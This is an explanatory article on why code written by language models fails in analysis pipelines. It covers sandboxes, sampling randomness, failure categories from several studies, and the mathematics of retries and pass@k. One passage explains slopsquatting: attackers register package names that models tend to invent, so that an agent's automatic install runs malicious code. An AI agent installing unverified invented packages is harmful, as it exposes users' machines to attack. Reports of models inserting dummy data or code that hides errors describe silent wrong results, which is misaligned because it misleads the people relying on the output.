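# Reliability of code execution in LLM-driven analysis pipelines: why programs fail, and what retries and error feedback change

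## How an analysis pipeline runs code written by a language model

An analysis pipeline is a sequence of computing steps that turns data into a result. One step might clean a table, the next fit a statistical model to it, and the last draw a chart. Programmers used to write every step by hand, but many now leave some or all of the writing to a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text, including computer code, that generates new text in response to a prompt.

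An LLM produces only text, so other software has to extract the program from the model's reply, run it and pass the result back. Fu, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this software the harness in *Code as Agent Harness*. It supplies the tools, isolated environments, validators and loops that let a model carry out a long task. An agent is a model that works inside a harness and takes a series of steps without a person directing each one.

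*Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (Gendreau-Distler, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes a five-step pipeline built around a measurement of the Higgs boson. The steps inspect the data files, convert them to numerical arrays, select and normalise the events, separate signal from background, and sort the events into categories. A conventional workflow manager, Snakemake, fixes the order of the steps. Within each step, an LLM acting as supervisor writes instructions, and a second LLM call turns them into a Python program.

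### One step, from prompt to output

A step starts with a prompt, which normally contains the task, some description of the data, and an output contract, which states the form, units and labels the result must have. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) describes a compact version of this setup, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote Python programs to answer questions from the data of Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In three of the four test conditions, the prompt included a metadata card with the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. The contract required each program to print a single object in JSON, a text format for structured data, with fields for the task, dataset, filters, result, unit and notes.

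A smaller, invented case is easier to follow line by line. A company keeps its sales in a file with the columns `Region`, `period` and `usd`, covering the fiscal years FY2023 to FY2025. A second file lists a dollar-to-euro rate for each year. The task is to compute total sales in euros for each region over the three years and print them as one JSON object. The prompt describes both files but leaves out the exact spelling of the column names, and the model writes this:

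```python
import pandas as pd

sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
rates = pd.read_csv("rates.csv")
totals = sales.groupby(["region", "period"], as_index=False)["usd"].sum()
totals = totals.merge(rates, on="period")
totals["eur"] = totals["usd"] * totals["eur_per_usd"]
print(totals.groupby("region")["eur"].sum().to_json())
```

The program uses pandas, the standard Python library for tables. It adds up the sales for each region and year, joins the exchange rates to these totals, converts them, and adds up the converted amounts.

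Before running the program, the harness may pass it through a static checker, which examines code without executing it. Necula's checker restricted which libraries a program could import and blocked dangerous constructs. The sales program would pass such a checker because its syntax is valid and it imports nothing suspicious. Its mistake appears only when the code runs on the file.

The program then goes to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what generated code can read, change, import or contact. These limits vary between sandboxes. Necula ran each program as a separate process for at most 45 seconds. The process could connect only to Eurostat's server and did not have the credential that the harness used to call the model. *ExecuGraph* (2026), a system for generating backend software, sets a default time limit of 5 seconds and removes Python's functions for running arbitrary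 code or opening network connections. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) describes a container with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory, a 45-second time limit and no network access. In the hosted sandbox that Anthropic's *Code execution tool* documents, a program gets one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access, so it can use only the libraries already installed.

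Sandboxes also differ in what they keep from one run to the next. The SageMath system starts a fresh interpreter for every call, so code that relies on a variable from an earlier call will crash. Anthropic lets developers reuse a container, which keeps its files. In newer versions of the tool, the container can also keep the program's variables, in which case the same code will work.

When the run ends, the harness collects what the program left behind. Ordinary output arrives on a channel named stdout and error messages on a second channel, stderr. The exit status is a number that the finished program hands to the operating system: 0 for success, anything else for failure. If a Python program crashes, stderr also holds a traceback, the report that names the error and the lines that led to it. For the sales program, with the lines from inside pandas cut out, it looks like this:

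```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "step1.py", line 5, in <module>
    totals = sales.groupby(["region", "period"], as_index=False)["usd"].sum()
KeyError: 'region'
```

The program stops at line 5 with exit status 1 because Python is case-sensitive and the file contains `Region` but not `region`.

Python can print a traceback only if it is still running when the program fails, so the SageMath system sorts failures into four kinds: code errors, which come with a traceback; container crashes; timeouts; and failures to start the container. These categories are useful because rewriting the program cannot help when the container never started.

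### What the harness can do after a failure

The simplest response is to stop. The harness records the step as failed, and either the pipeline ends there or a person takes over.

A second possibility is a blind retry. After a program fails, the harness sends the original prompt again, and the model writes a new program without seeing the old one or its error. One of Necula's conditions worked this way.

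The third is repair, in which the model receives its failed program and the resulting error. In the Higgs pipeline, the supervisor gets the error message, its original instruction, the generated code and a debugging prompt, and then writes revised instructions for the coder. For the sales program, a repair prompt would contain the eight lines of code and `KeyError: 'region'`, from which a model can guess that the column name is wrong. The traceback does not list the actual column names, so the model would have to guess the right one or print them.

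Designers also decide how much information about an error to give the model. Necula's repair condition supplied cleaned-up diagnostics from the checker, the run or the output validation, but never the right answer. In one workflow in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the feedback includes the sandbox error but not the test code, so that the model cannot write its program to fit the tests.

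In many agents, nobody explicitly chooses between retry and repair. The agent in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) has up to 30 turns for a task. If a program runs longer than 100 seconds, the harness kills it and returns the timeout to the model as an error, and the model may try faster code. Unless the harness deletes the failed program and its error, they stay in the conversation, so every further attempt is a repair.

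Each of these loops needs a limit. The attempt budget is the maximum number of programs the model may submit for one step, including the first. Necula's budget was three, which allowed the original program and up to two more. Other researchers count differently. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues allowed up to three rounds of self-correction after the first program in their standard design, which makes an attempt budget of four, and up to five rounds in one set of experiments.

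### Why the same prompt can produce different programs

A blind retry gives the model the same input, but the model can still write a different program because an LLM usually generates its words partly at random.

The model builds its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it computes a score for every token it knows, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. This drawing is called sampling. A setting named temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the high scores. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) gives the usual formula for the probability of token *i*, where *y* stands for the scores and *T* for the temperature:

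p(i) = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T)

Suppose the model is about to write the column name in the sales program and only two candidates matter, `region` with a score of 2 and `Region` with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the model writes `region` 73% of the time and `Region` 27% of the time. The probability of `region` rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. Whether line 5 crashes depends on this one draw. A real program contains hundreds of such draws, and each one changes the text that all later draws depend on.

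As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top-scoring token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software picks the highest-scoring token each time instead. This is called greedy, or deterministic, decoding, and in the example it always gives `region`. A blind retry then returns the same program, which crashes on the same line, so a pipeline that allows three attempts gets the same error three times.

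In practice, a model's output can vary even at temperature 0. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues saw slight variation at that setting, which they attributed to other sampling settings and to reasoning models that raise the temperature internally. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces much of the remaining variation to the servers. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds. That size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can't control. The resulting change in the tokens' scores is very small, but it can reverse the ranking of two tokens that are almost tied, and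 the replies then differ from that point on. A blind retry at temperature 0 may therefore return the same program, and probably will if no choice between tokens was close, but neither the same program nor a different one is guaranteed.

Developers cannot set the temperature for some of the strongest current models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, requests must omit the temperature whenever the model's reasoning is switched on, and reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature and the related sampling settings. A blind retry with these models is therefore always a new draw, but it can still produce the same program. If the model gives `region` a very high score, it will keep writing `region`.

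### Not running, running wrong, running right

Suppose the harness selects repair, and the model replaces `region` with `Region` throughout. The program now runs to the end, exits with status 0 and prints a JSON object with a total for each region. All the signs available to the harness indicate that the step has worked.

The totals are wrong because the last year is labelled `FY2025` in the sales file but `FY25` in the exchange rates. By default, the pandas `merge` command keeps only the rows whose labels occur in both tables, so it drops all the sales for that year. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (2026) demonstrates the same behaviour in R, where joining two tables with no matching labels gives an empty table without an error or warning. Differences in letter case can also cause this, as a worked example in *Pandas for Reproducible Data Analysis* (2026) shows. The first program crashed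 because of a stray capital in a column's name, whereas a stray capital among the labels inside a column would only have removed some rows.

With sales of $100 a year in the North and $80 in the South, and a rate of 0.9 throughout, the versions of the program compare as follows. The last version also converts `FY25` to `FY2025` before the join.

| Version | Exit status | Output | Execution success | Correct |
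|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups by `region` | 1 | Traceback, no totals | No | No |
| Groups by `Region` | 0 | `{"North":180.0,"South":144.0}` | Yes | No |
| Groups by `Region`, year labels matched | 0 | `{"North":270.0,"South":216.0}` | Yes | Yes |

Execution success means that the program starts, finishes within its limits and returns output in the required form, whether or not the answer is right. An exit status of 0 doesn't guarantee this. If the last version had printed the correct totals as a plain table, the step would still have failed, because the contract required JSON. Correctness means that the output matches a reference answer or meets the task's full specification. *ScienceAgentBench* (2024), a test of agents on scientific data analysis, makes a similar distinction. It counts an execution as valid if the program runs without errors and saves its output under the right file name,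 and it judges separately whether the output meets the task's criteria. Necula counts an answer as exact only if the run is valid and the dataset, filters, shape, values and unit are all right.

Researchers can apply such standards because they prepared the answers beforehand, but a working pipeline has no answer key. Its harness can check directly whether a program executes successfully, but it can check correctness only as far as somebody has written the specification in a form that a program can test. The harness stops, retries or repairs only after it detects a failure, and it detects none in the second sales program. This is a silent error, a plausible but wrong result with no sign of failure.

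A person who knew the business might notice that the reported sales were a third too low. In an unattended pipeline, the next program reads the JSON object instead. If that program sets next year's budget for each region, it will treat two years of sales as three, and it too will exit with status 0.

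## Why generated programs fail to run

A traceback names the line where a program stopped, but the mistake is often elsewhere. A `KeyError`, for example, shows only that a lookup failed. The model may have mistyped a column name that was already in its context, which it can correct immediately. Or it may have written the code without having the file's column names in its context, in which case it has to inspect the file first. Sorting failures by their cause is therefore more useful than sorting them by error name.

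Every program in an analysis pipeline makes assumptions about its language, libraries, data, environment, available resources and the output it must produce. The sales program from the previous section could fail if any of these assumptions is wrong.

| What the program got wrong | Example | What the harness receives |
|---|---|---|
| Language | `print(total.to_json())`, although the variable is `totals` | `NameError: name 'total' is not defined` |
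| Library | `sales.sort_values("usd", descending=True)` | `TypeError`: unexpected keyword argument `descending` |
| Data | `sales["usd"].astype(float)`, although one cell holds `1,200` | `ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,200'` |
| Environment | `import polars`, although the sandbox lacks that package | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'polars'` |
| Resources | `sales.merge(sales, how="cross")` on 100,000 rows, which asks for 10 billion rows | `MemoryError`, or a killed process with no traceback |
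| Output contract | `print("Totals:", totals.to_json())` | Exit status 0, then a parsing error in the harness itself |

### The language and its libraries

Python checks the syntax of a whole file before it runs the first line, so a missing bracket stops the program at once. It checks whether a name is defined only when it runs the line that uses it. If a program spends forty minutes fitting a statistical model and then tries to print `total` instead of `totals`, it will crash at that line and lose the fitted model unless the model was already saved.

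Compilers for languages such as C++ and Rust catch an undefined name before the program starts, but Python does not. For this reason, *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) left Python out of its study of 86,726 compilation and runtime errors. The errors came from programs that seven models wrote for programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. An LLM classified the errors, and on a sample of 600 its labels exactly matched human labels in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of error. Most compilation errors were simple. For example, GPT-4.1-mini declared two variables of type `uint32_t` without including the header file that defines it.

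The study also shows that a lower crash rate can mean that a language checks for fewer errors. Numeric overflow, in which a result is too large for the space reserved for it, made up 44% of the runtime errors in Rust but only about 4% to 5% in C, C++ and Java. In debug mode, Rust checks for overflow and stops the program when it occurs, while programs in the other three languages usually continue with a wrong number.

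Mistakes in library calls often come from old code. The pandas library removed the `append` method of its tables in version 2.0, but years of published examples still use it, and a model trained on them may write `totals.append(row)` and get an `AttributeError`. Models also mix up the syntax of similar libraries. The argument `descending=True` in the table above is correct in Polars, another Python library for tables, but the pandas equivalent is `ascending=False`.

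Such mistakes still occurred in early 2026. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested four harnesses with three models each on 344 data-science tasks. When OpenAI's Codex harness ran Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, the agent often passed invalid arguments to functions and left quotation marks out of shell commands.

### The data, and a physics pipeline in detail

A model often writes its program before it has seen the data, so it has to guess file paths, column names and types. Some wrong guesses crash the program, while others let it run and produce a wrong result. If Python reads the amount `1,200` as text, multiplying it by 0.9 raises an error, but multiplying it by 2 repeats the text and gives `1,2001,200`.

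The Higgs boson pipeline described in the previous section provides the most detailed record of this problem. Gendreau-Distler and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of mid-2025, as both supervisor and coder. For their main experiment they combined the five steps into three stages:

- Data preparation covers the first three steps. The files it reads are in ROOT, the standard format of particle physics.
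- Signal-background separation calls a ready-made function that trains a classifier to tell Higgs events from others.
- Categorisation divides the events by their classifier score and keeps adding boundaries until a new one improves the expected significance by less than 5%.

Each stage ran 219 times, with up to five corrections allowed per trial, because early tests had suggested that further attempts rarely helped and cost much more. The success rates were 58% for data preparation, 88% for separation and 74% for categorisation. Each stage was judged separately. If a pipeline had to complete all three, and failures were independent across stages, it would succeed about 38% of the time.

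The researchers then read the logs of the failed trials and sorted the failures by cause. The study does not count crashes and wrong results separately, so the last column below is an inference from its category descriptions.

| Cause | Data preparation | Separation | Categorisation | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data weights are zero | 41 | 0 | 0 | Wrong result |
| Dummy data created | 15 | 4 | 4 | Wrong result |
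| Semantic error | 6 | 5 | 17 | Wrong result |
| Intermediate file not found | 17 | 13 | 6 | Crash |
| Function-calling error | 1 | 3 | 26 | Crash |
| Incorrect branch name | 9 | 0 | 0 | Crash |
| Other | 4 | 0 | 4 | Unclear |
| Total | 93 | 25 | 57 | |

A weight is how much an event counts in the analysis, so a program that sets every weight to zero discards its data, even though it runs to the end. Dummy data are made-up values that the model substitutes for the real ones. The study defines a semantic error as code that runs but does something other than what the prompt asked for. These three causes account for 92 of the 175 failures, and the three causes that normally crash the program account for 75.

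The harness compared each output with a reference solution and accepted only an exact match, so the success rates measure correctness, and execution success must have been higher. In data preparation, only 27 failures have a cause that would normally crash a program, and another 4 are unclear. If the inference in the last column is right, about 86% of the trials ended with a program that ran, but only 58% ended with the right arrays. This could also explain why more corrections rarely helped, because the correction loop starts when a program produces an error, and a program that sets every weight to zero runs without one.

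The same mistake can take either form, depending on how the model writes the code. A branch in a ROOT file is roughly what a column is in a table. A program that asks for a branch that does not exist will normally crash, but a cautious-looking program might contain these invented lines:

```python
try:
    weights = events["event_weight"]
except KeyError:
    weights = np.zeros(len(events))
```

If the branch has a different name, this version runs without raising an error and gives every event a weight of zero. The model has turned a crash that the harness could have repaired into a silent error.

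Gendreau-Distler and colleagues attribute most of the trouble in data preparation to the agent's lack of context about the objects inside the files. Before comparing more models, they rewrote the prompt, split data preparation back into three steps, stated the locations of the input files and reduced the limit on corrections to three. Nine of the 20 models they tested completed every step at least once. Because several things changed at once and most models had only about ten trials per step, the comparison cannot show how much the extra context helped.

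### Missing, blocked and invented packages

Some programs fail in the sandbox but would run on another computer. The sandbox may lack or forbid a package they import, or an outside service may refuse a request.

*NS-Copilot* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for analysing brain recordings, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 writes programs that prepare the recordings and pass them to specialised neural networks. There were 25 code failures in 325 attempts to run a program. In 17 of these, the code itself was wrong, for instance because it referred to the wrong variable or expected labels in a different format. The other 8 programs tried to import a library that the sandbox did not permit. They may have contained no other mistake, and listing the permitted libraries in the prompt might have prevented these failures.

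Environment problems were much more prominent in *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents had to carry out 461 experiments from 51 published AI papers. Agents received each paper's code with important scripts removed, so they had to work with somebody else's software and the packages it needed. Of the execution-phase failures, 29% came from the environment or its dependencies, such as a missing PyTorch machine-learning library, and 24% came from scripts and files, such as missing trained model weights. The models dated from late 2024 and early 2025, and the best agent produced code that ran in only a third of the tasks checked.

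#### When the package does not exist

A model can also import a package that does not exist. Having trained on thousands of package names, it can generate a plausible new one, such as `embedflow` or `vectorcache`. In a sandbox without internet access, the program stops with a `ModuleNotFoundError`.

The risk is greater if the agent can install packages, because the obvious response to that error is to run `pip install` with the missing name. This downloads the package from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where almost anyone can register an unused name. An attacker who knows which names models tend to invent can register one and upload malicious code under it. The installation then succeeds, the attacker's code runs on the machine, and the original error disappears. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

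Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for such names and tested it with small models that run on personal computers. The detector first checks whether a name exists on PyPI. If it does, a classifier judges whether the package is suspicious, mainly by checking whether PyPI lists any maintainers and a link to the source code. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024.

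The detector flagged a package in 114 of 300 first answers. A single retry at a higher temperature produced an answer without a flagged package in 28 of these cases, about a quarter. The system then passed the remaining 86 cases to a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, which produced such an answer in 14 of the 85 it processed. The other case did not run because of a service error, a rate limit at the company hosting the models. In total, 228 of the 300 prompts led to an answer without a flagged package.

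Raj and Sahu suggest that the larger model helped so little because the two models belong to the same family. They found the same invented names in both models' answers and recommend a second model from a different developer, although they did not test one.

These figures are a poor guide to ordinary analysis work with a strong model. About 105 of the prompts were adversarial. Some named a fictitious package, and others invited the model to invent one. After the retry, flagged packages remained for none of the 20 data-engineering prompts but for 73% of prompts in the worst adversarial group.

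The detector also raised false alarms. About half of its 179 flags were for names that exist on PyPI, including 36 for `pil`. `PIL` is the correct name for importing Pillow, an image library, so `import PIL` works wherever Pillow is installed. The flag makes sense only for installation, since `pip install pil` requests a different project. Another 10 flags were for `faiss`, which is also the import name of a real library. The detector checked imports and installation commands in the same way, so its count includes correct code as well as invented packages.

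#### Writing the installation instructions

Installing scientific software can be hard even when every package exists. Many supercomputing centres use a package manager called Spack, which needs a recipe for each program. The recipe is a short piece of Python that lists the program's versions, build options and dependencies (the other packages it needs). In *LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software*, Melone, Nichols and colleagues (2025) asked models to write recipes for 308 packages that already had human-written ones.

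A recipe for the package manager Spack has to pass three checks. Spack must load it as Python, find a consistent set of dependencies and options, and then build and install the software. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-5 wrote a recipe that installed in 19.7% of cases. Most of the failed recipes were valid Python but failed the second check because the dependencies or their constraints were wrong.

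In the best configuration, the model had two recipes for similar packages, a condensed summary of the software's build files and up to five repair attempts. With this support, 82.9% of its recipes installed successfully. The difference between 19.7% and 82.9% therefore reflects both better information and repair.

Some of the remaining failures were not the model's fault. Only about 76% of the recipes written by people installed in the same test environment, partly because some of the software or its dependencies no longer build. GPT-5's agent could keep changing a recipe until it installed in this environment, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-5 is a better packager than the human maintainers. A recipe can also install while leaving out most of what users need. Melone and colleagues show a generated recipe for the geometry library CGAL that contains only a version, whereas the human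 recipe contains 182 lines of dependencies, constraints and options.

Clearer error reports helped a weaker model. Spack's audit command inspects a recipe without building anything and lists problems such as undefined dependencies. When the repair prompt included the audit report, GPT-4.1's success rate after five attempts rose from 38.9% to 60%.

Melone and colleagues also let GPT-5 continue for up to 30 attempts, this time with one similar recipe as a guide. The success rate reached 74% by the fifth attempt and levelled off at about 83% after roughly fifteen. For two packages, the model alternated between errors because fixing one problem brought back the other. This can easily happen with dependencies, for example when a program needs a recent version of one library but a second library works only with an old version of the first. Requiring the recent version causes a conflict, and removing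 the requirement brings back the original build error. Each error message is accurate, but neither describes both constraints.

### Limits on time, memory and output

A timeout can mean that a program was stuck or that it needed a little more time, and the harness often cannot distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues allowed each program 300 seconds and scored any run that exceeded the limit as zero. One of their neural networks, BrainOmni, needed more computation than the others. On the task of recognising Alzheimer's disease and a related dementia, its average score over eight runs was 21 out of 100, the lowest of the seven configurations. When they repeated the runs with a longer limit, all eight finished, in 318 to 680 seconds, and the average rose to 62, the highest of the seven.

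In AgenticDataBench, Sun and colleagues reran samples of up to ten tasks that had failed because of a time or step limit. Raising the limits did not significantly improve the scores. More steps only prolonged unproductive loops, and more time per step sometimes led the agent to a less effective approach. The BrainOmni programs, by contrast, were working and only needed up to about twice the time. It is therefore worth checking whether a program was making progress before raising its limit.

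Agents can also avoid some timeouts by handling data more economically. Many of the marketing tasks in AgenticDataBench use files of about 1 GB. Several harnesses start a new program at every step, so the agent loads the same file again and again. The harness Smolagents keeps loaded data in memory between steps, and it achieved the best score on these tasks. The way a program reads a file matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes loaded only the columns it needed, as in this example:

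```python
pd.read_parquet("users.parquet", columns=["user_id", "paid"])
```

A time limit can affect the result even if the final program finishes within it. The DA-Agent harness stopped any step that ran longer than a minute. This was too short to train some statistical models on large tables, so the agents switched to simpler models. Their final programs ran successfully, and the exit status did not show that the time limit had determined the method.

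A program that computes the right totals can still break the output contract. In the last row of the first table, the word `Totals:` makes the output invalid JSON. A program can also print valid JSON with the wrong labels. In the repeated BrainOmni runs, the generated programs stored the results for each diagnosis under names that varied between runs. Liu and colleagues could not establish a reliable order for the diagnoses in all eight runs, so they left those results out.

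The model's reply may also have to follow a required format. Smolagents requires the model to put its program between two tags. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, sometimes omitted the tags, so the harness could not extract a program to run. The resulting repeated parsing errors had nothing to do with the quality of the code.

### Why the percentages cannot be pooled

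These studies count different things, so their results can't be combined to show what share of failures comes from each cause.

| Study | Models | What it counts | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendreau-Distler and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials that still fail after up to five corrections | Crashes and wrong results |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Attempts to run a program | Code errors and blocked imports, but no timeouts or wrong results |
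| Kon and colleagues | Five models from late 2024 and early 2025 | Problems found in logs and in comparisons with the reference solution | Faults in design, code, execution and conclusions |
| Sun and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5, Qwen3.5 | Steps in one analysis, failed tasks in another | Timeouts, step limits, failed self-repair and mistakes in seven areas of data work |

An agent's failure rate can differ greatly depending on whether programs or tasks are counted. If the first program crashes and the second succeeds in each of 100 tasks, half of the programs have failed but none of the tasks have.

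Of the twelve combinations of model and harness in AgenticDataBench, the one with the lowest share of successful steps had the highest overall score. The Codex harness with Kimi-K2.5 scored 48.8 out of 100, although only 59.5% of its steps succeeded. It took about 40 steps per task, so roughly 16 failed, but it scored well because it tried many approaches quickly and used the errors to improve them. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same harness completed 92.2% of its steps successfully but scored only 31.6, the lowest of the twelve. The agent often stopped early in that combination without producing a solution.

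The failures a study excludes matter just as much. Liu and colleagues report that 92.3% of attempts succeeded at the code level and that the failures were explicit errors, not silent ones. But they counted only explicit errors as failures, so the figure cannot show how many of the other 300 programs returned a wrong result. Their count also omits timeouts, which badly distorted the BrainOmni results.

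Even categories with similar names cover different mistakes. The environment category in EXP-Bench includes missing libraries, but also an unrecognised simulated game world. Its category for scripts and files includes a call to a library that requested an image model by an unrecognised name, which the scheme used here would count as a library mistake. Its percentages for the four phases of an experiment add up to far more than 100, so the 29% for environment faults is probably a share of the execution problems alone. It cannot be compared with the 32% of code failures caused by blocked imports in NS-Copilot.

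### What newer models have changed

Early research agents often failed before producing any results. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025), Beel, Kan and Baumgart tested a Sakana AI system that proposes research ideas, programs the experiments and writes up the results. Coding errors prevented the experiments for five of its twelve ideas from running.

The 2026 figures look much better, but they come from different tasks, so comparisons within a single study are more reliable. Nogueira and colleagues gave the same contest problems to models of different ages and sizes. The table shows the compilation errors in C++ code from four of these models.

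| Model | All compilation errors | Missing imports | Incompatible types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2,486 | 1,331 | 569 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 571 | 532 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 347 | 198 | 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 102 | 1 | 30 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the most recent of the four models (August 2025), almost never omitted an import. It made far fewer incompatible-type errors than Qwen2.5 14B, but because it had so few missing imports, type errors make up a larger share of its total, at 29% compared with 23%. Missing imports accounted for 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors, so a harness that added them automatically would have removed most of that model's compilation errors.

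The Spack study found a similar difference between models. GPT-5's recipes installed within five repair attempts in 78% of cases, averaged over the configurations tested, compared with 41% for GPT-4.1, 39% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22% for Mistral Large 2.1. In the physics study, the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 models also made fewer logic and syntax mistakes than smaller models, though most of those results are based on about ten trials per step.

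Among the early-2026 models that Sun and colleagues tested, the largest share of failures came from data analysis itself, such as checking data, summarising them and calculating statistics. The technical failures depended strongly on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 97.0% of its steps successfully in Smolagents and 91.9% in DA-Agent, and it finished 99.7% of tasks in Claude Code but only 88.1% in Codex. A team that changes its harness or model should measure the failure rate again, and the strongest models of December 2026 are newer than any in these studies.

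## What another attempt achieves without feedback

A blind retry gives the model no new information, so it helps only if the next program happens to come out differently. In practice, a few retries leave many more failures than the simplest calculation predicts (almost none), mainly because some tasks are far harder than others.

### The basic formulas

Suppose that every program the model writes for a step has the same probability *p* of running, and that the attempts are independent, which means that one failure does not change the chances of the next attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them runs is therefore:

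1 − (1 − p)^n

If 70% of programs run and the attempt budget is three, this gives 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%.

The harness stops at the first program that runs, so it rarely uses the whole budget. It always makes the first attempt, makes the second with probability 1 − p, and makes the third with probability (1 − p)². Adding these up gives the expected number of attempts:

1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(n−1) = (1 − (1 − p)^n) / p

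In the same example, the average is 0.973 / 0.7, or about 1.39 programs per step. Allowing a third attempt adds only 0.09 to that average, because most steps succeed within the first two.

The attempts are not independent under greedy decoding, which usually returns the same program again.

### Pass@k, and who recognises the success

Researchers usually report the value of repeated attempts as pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent programs solves a task, averaged over all tasks. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's original Codex model. For each task, the model writes *m* programs, where *m* is at least *k*, and the researchers count the number *c* that are correct. They then work out what share of all possible selections of *k* programs would include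 a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If 3 of 10 programs are correct and *k* is 2, 21 of the 45 possible pairs contain no correct program, so the estimate is 24/45, or 53.3%. The simple formula would give 51% from the observed rate of 30%. It is too low on average because the observed rate is uncertain, and underestimating that rate raises the calculated failure rate more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

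Pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct program. Chen and colleagues describe this selector as an oracle that already knows the tests. A harness without an answer key accepts the first program that runs.

Suppose that 60% of programs are correct, 20% run but give a wrong answer, and 20% crash. For correct answers, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Within three attempts, the harness has a 99.2% chance of getting a program that runs, but only three quarters of the programs that run are correct, so its chance of ending with a correct answer is 74.4%. More attempts could not raise this above 75%.

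Generating more answers also helps little when the correct one can't be reliably identified. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of a set of maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When majority voting or a scoring model selected the answer, the largest improvement in the share solved over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

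In data analysis, a new attempt can also change the method. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) ran each configuration of a data-analysis task ten times. The code was almost always structurally valid, but the models made different choices about missing values and which records to include, and the estimated slopes varied in sign and size. A retry after a crash may therefore run a different analysis from the one the first program attempted.

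### Why the average success rate misleads

The simple formula needs the success rate of one particular task, but people often use the average over many tasks. Suppose that a pipeline handles 1,000 tasks. On 800 of them, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.95, and on the other 200 with probability 0.10. The average success rate for one attempt is 78%, from which the formula predicts that three attempts will succeed on 98.9% of tasks. The actual figure is 85.4%:

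| Attempt | Easy tasks left | Hard tasks left | Successes | Success rate of this attempt | Tasks solved so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 780 | 78% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 40 | 180 | 56 | 25% | 83.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 162 | 18 | 11% | 85.4% |

The first attempt solves nearly all the easy tasks, so 82% of the tasks that reach the second attempt are hard. A failure is therefore evidence that the task was hard to begin with.

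The average rate also underestimates the number of attempts, giving 1.27 per task when the true figure is 1.38. The hard tasks account for 39% of all attempts, although they make up only 20% of the tasks.

When tasks vary in difficulty, repeated failure is more likely than the average failure rate implies. For example, the probability of failing all three attempts is 0.0001 for an easy task and 0.729 for a hard one, which averages 0.146 if 80% of tasks are easy and 20% are hard. If every task had the average failure rate of 0.22 per attempt, the probability would be 0.22³, or about 0.011.

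### A whole range of difficulties

Real tasks rarely fall into two distinct groups, so the usual model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. This distribution can take many shapes between 0 and 1, and its density at *p* is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). The average success rate is α / (α + β), and a small α means many tasks have a success rate near zero.

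The beta distribution makes retries easy to calculate. As Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, show, the tasks that remain after *n* failures again follow a beta distribution, with β + n in place of β. The next attempt therefore succeeds with probability:

α / (α + β + n)

With α = 0.78 and β = 0.22, the first attempt succeeds on 78% of tasks. The next attempt succeeds on 39% of tasks that have failed once, 26% of those that have failed twice and 19.5% of those that have failed three times.

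The table compares three sets of tasks that all have an average success rate of 78%.

| Attempts allowed | Every task at 78% | Two groups, 95% and 10% | Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| 2 | 95.2% | 83.6% | 86.6% |
| 3 | 98.9% | 85.4% | 90.1% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |

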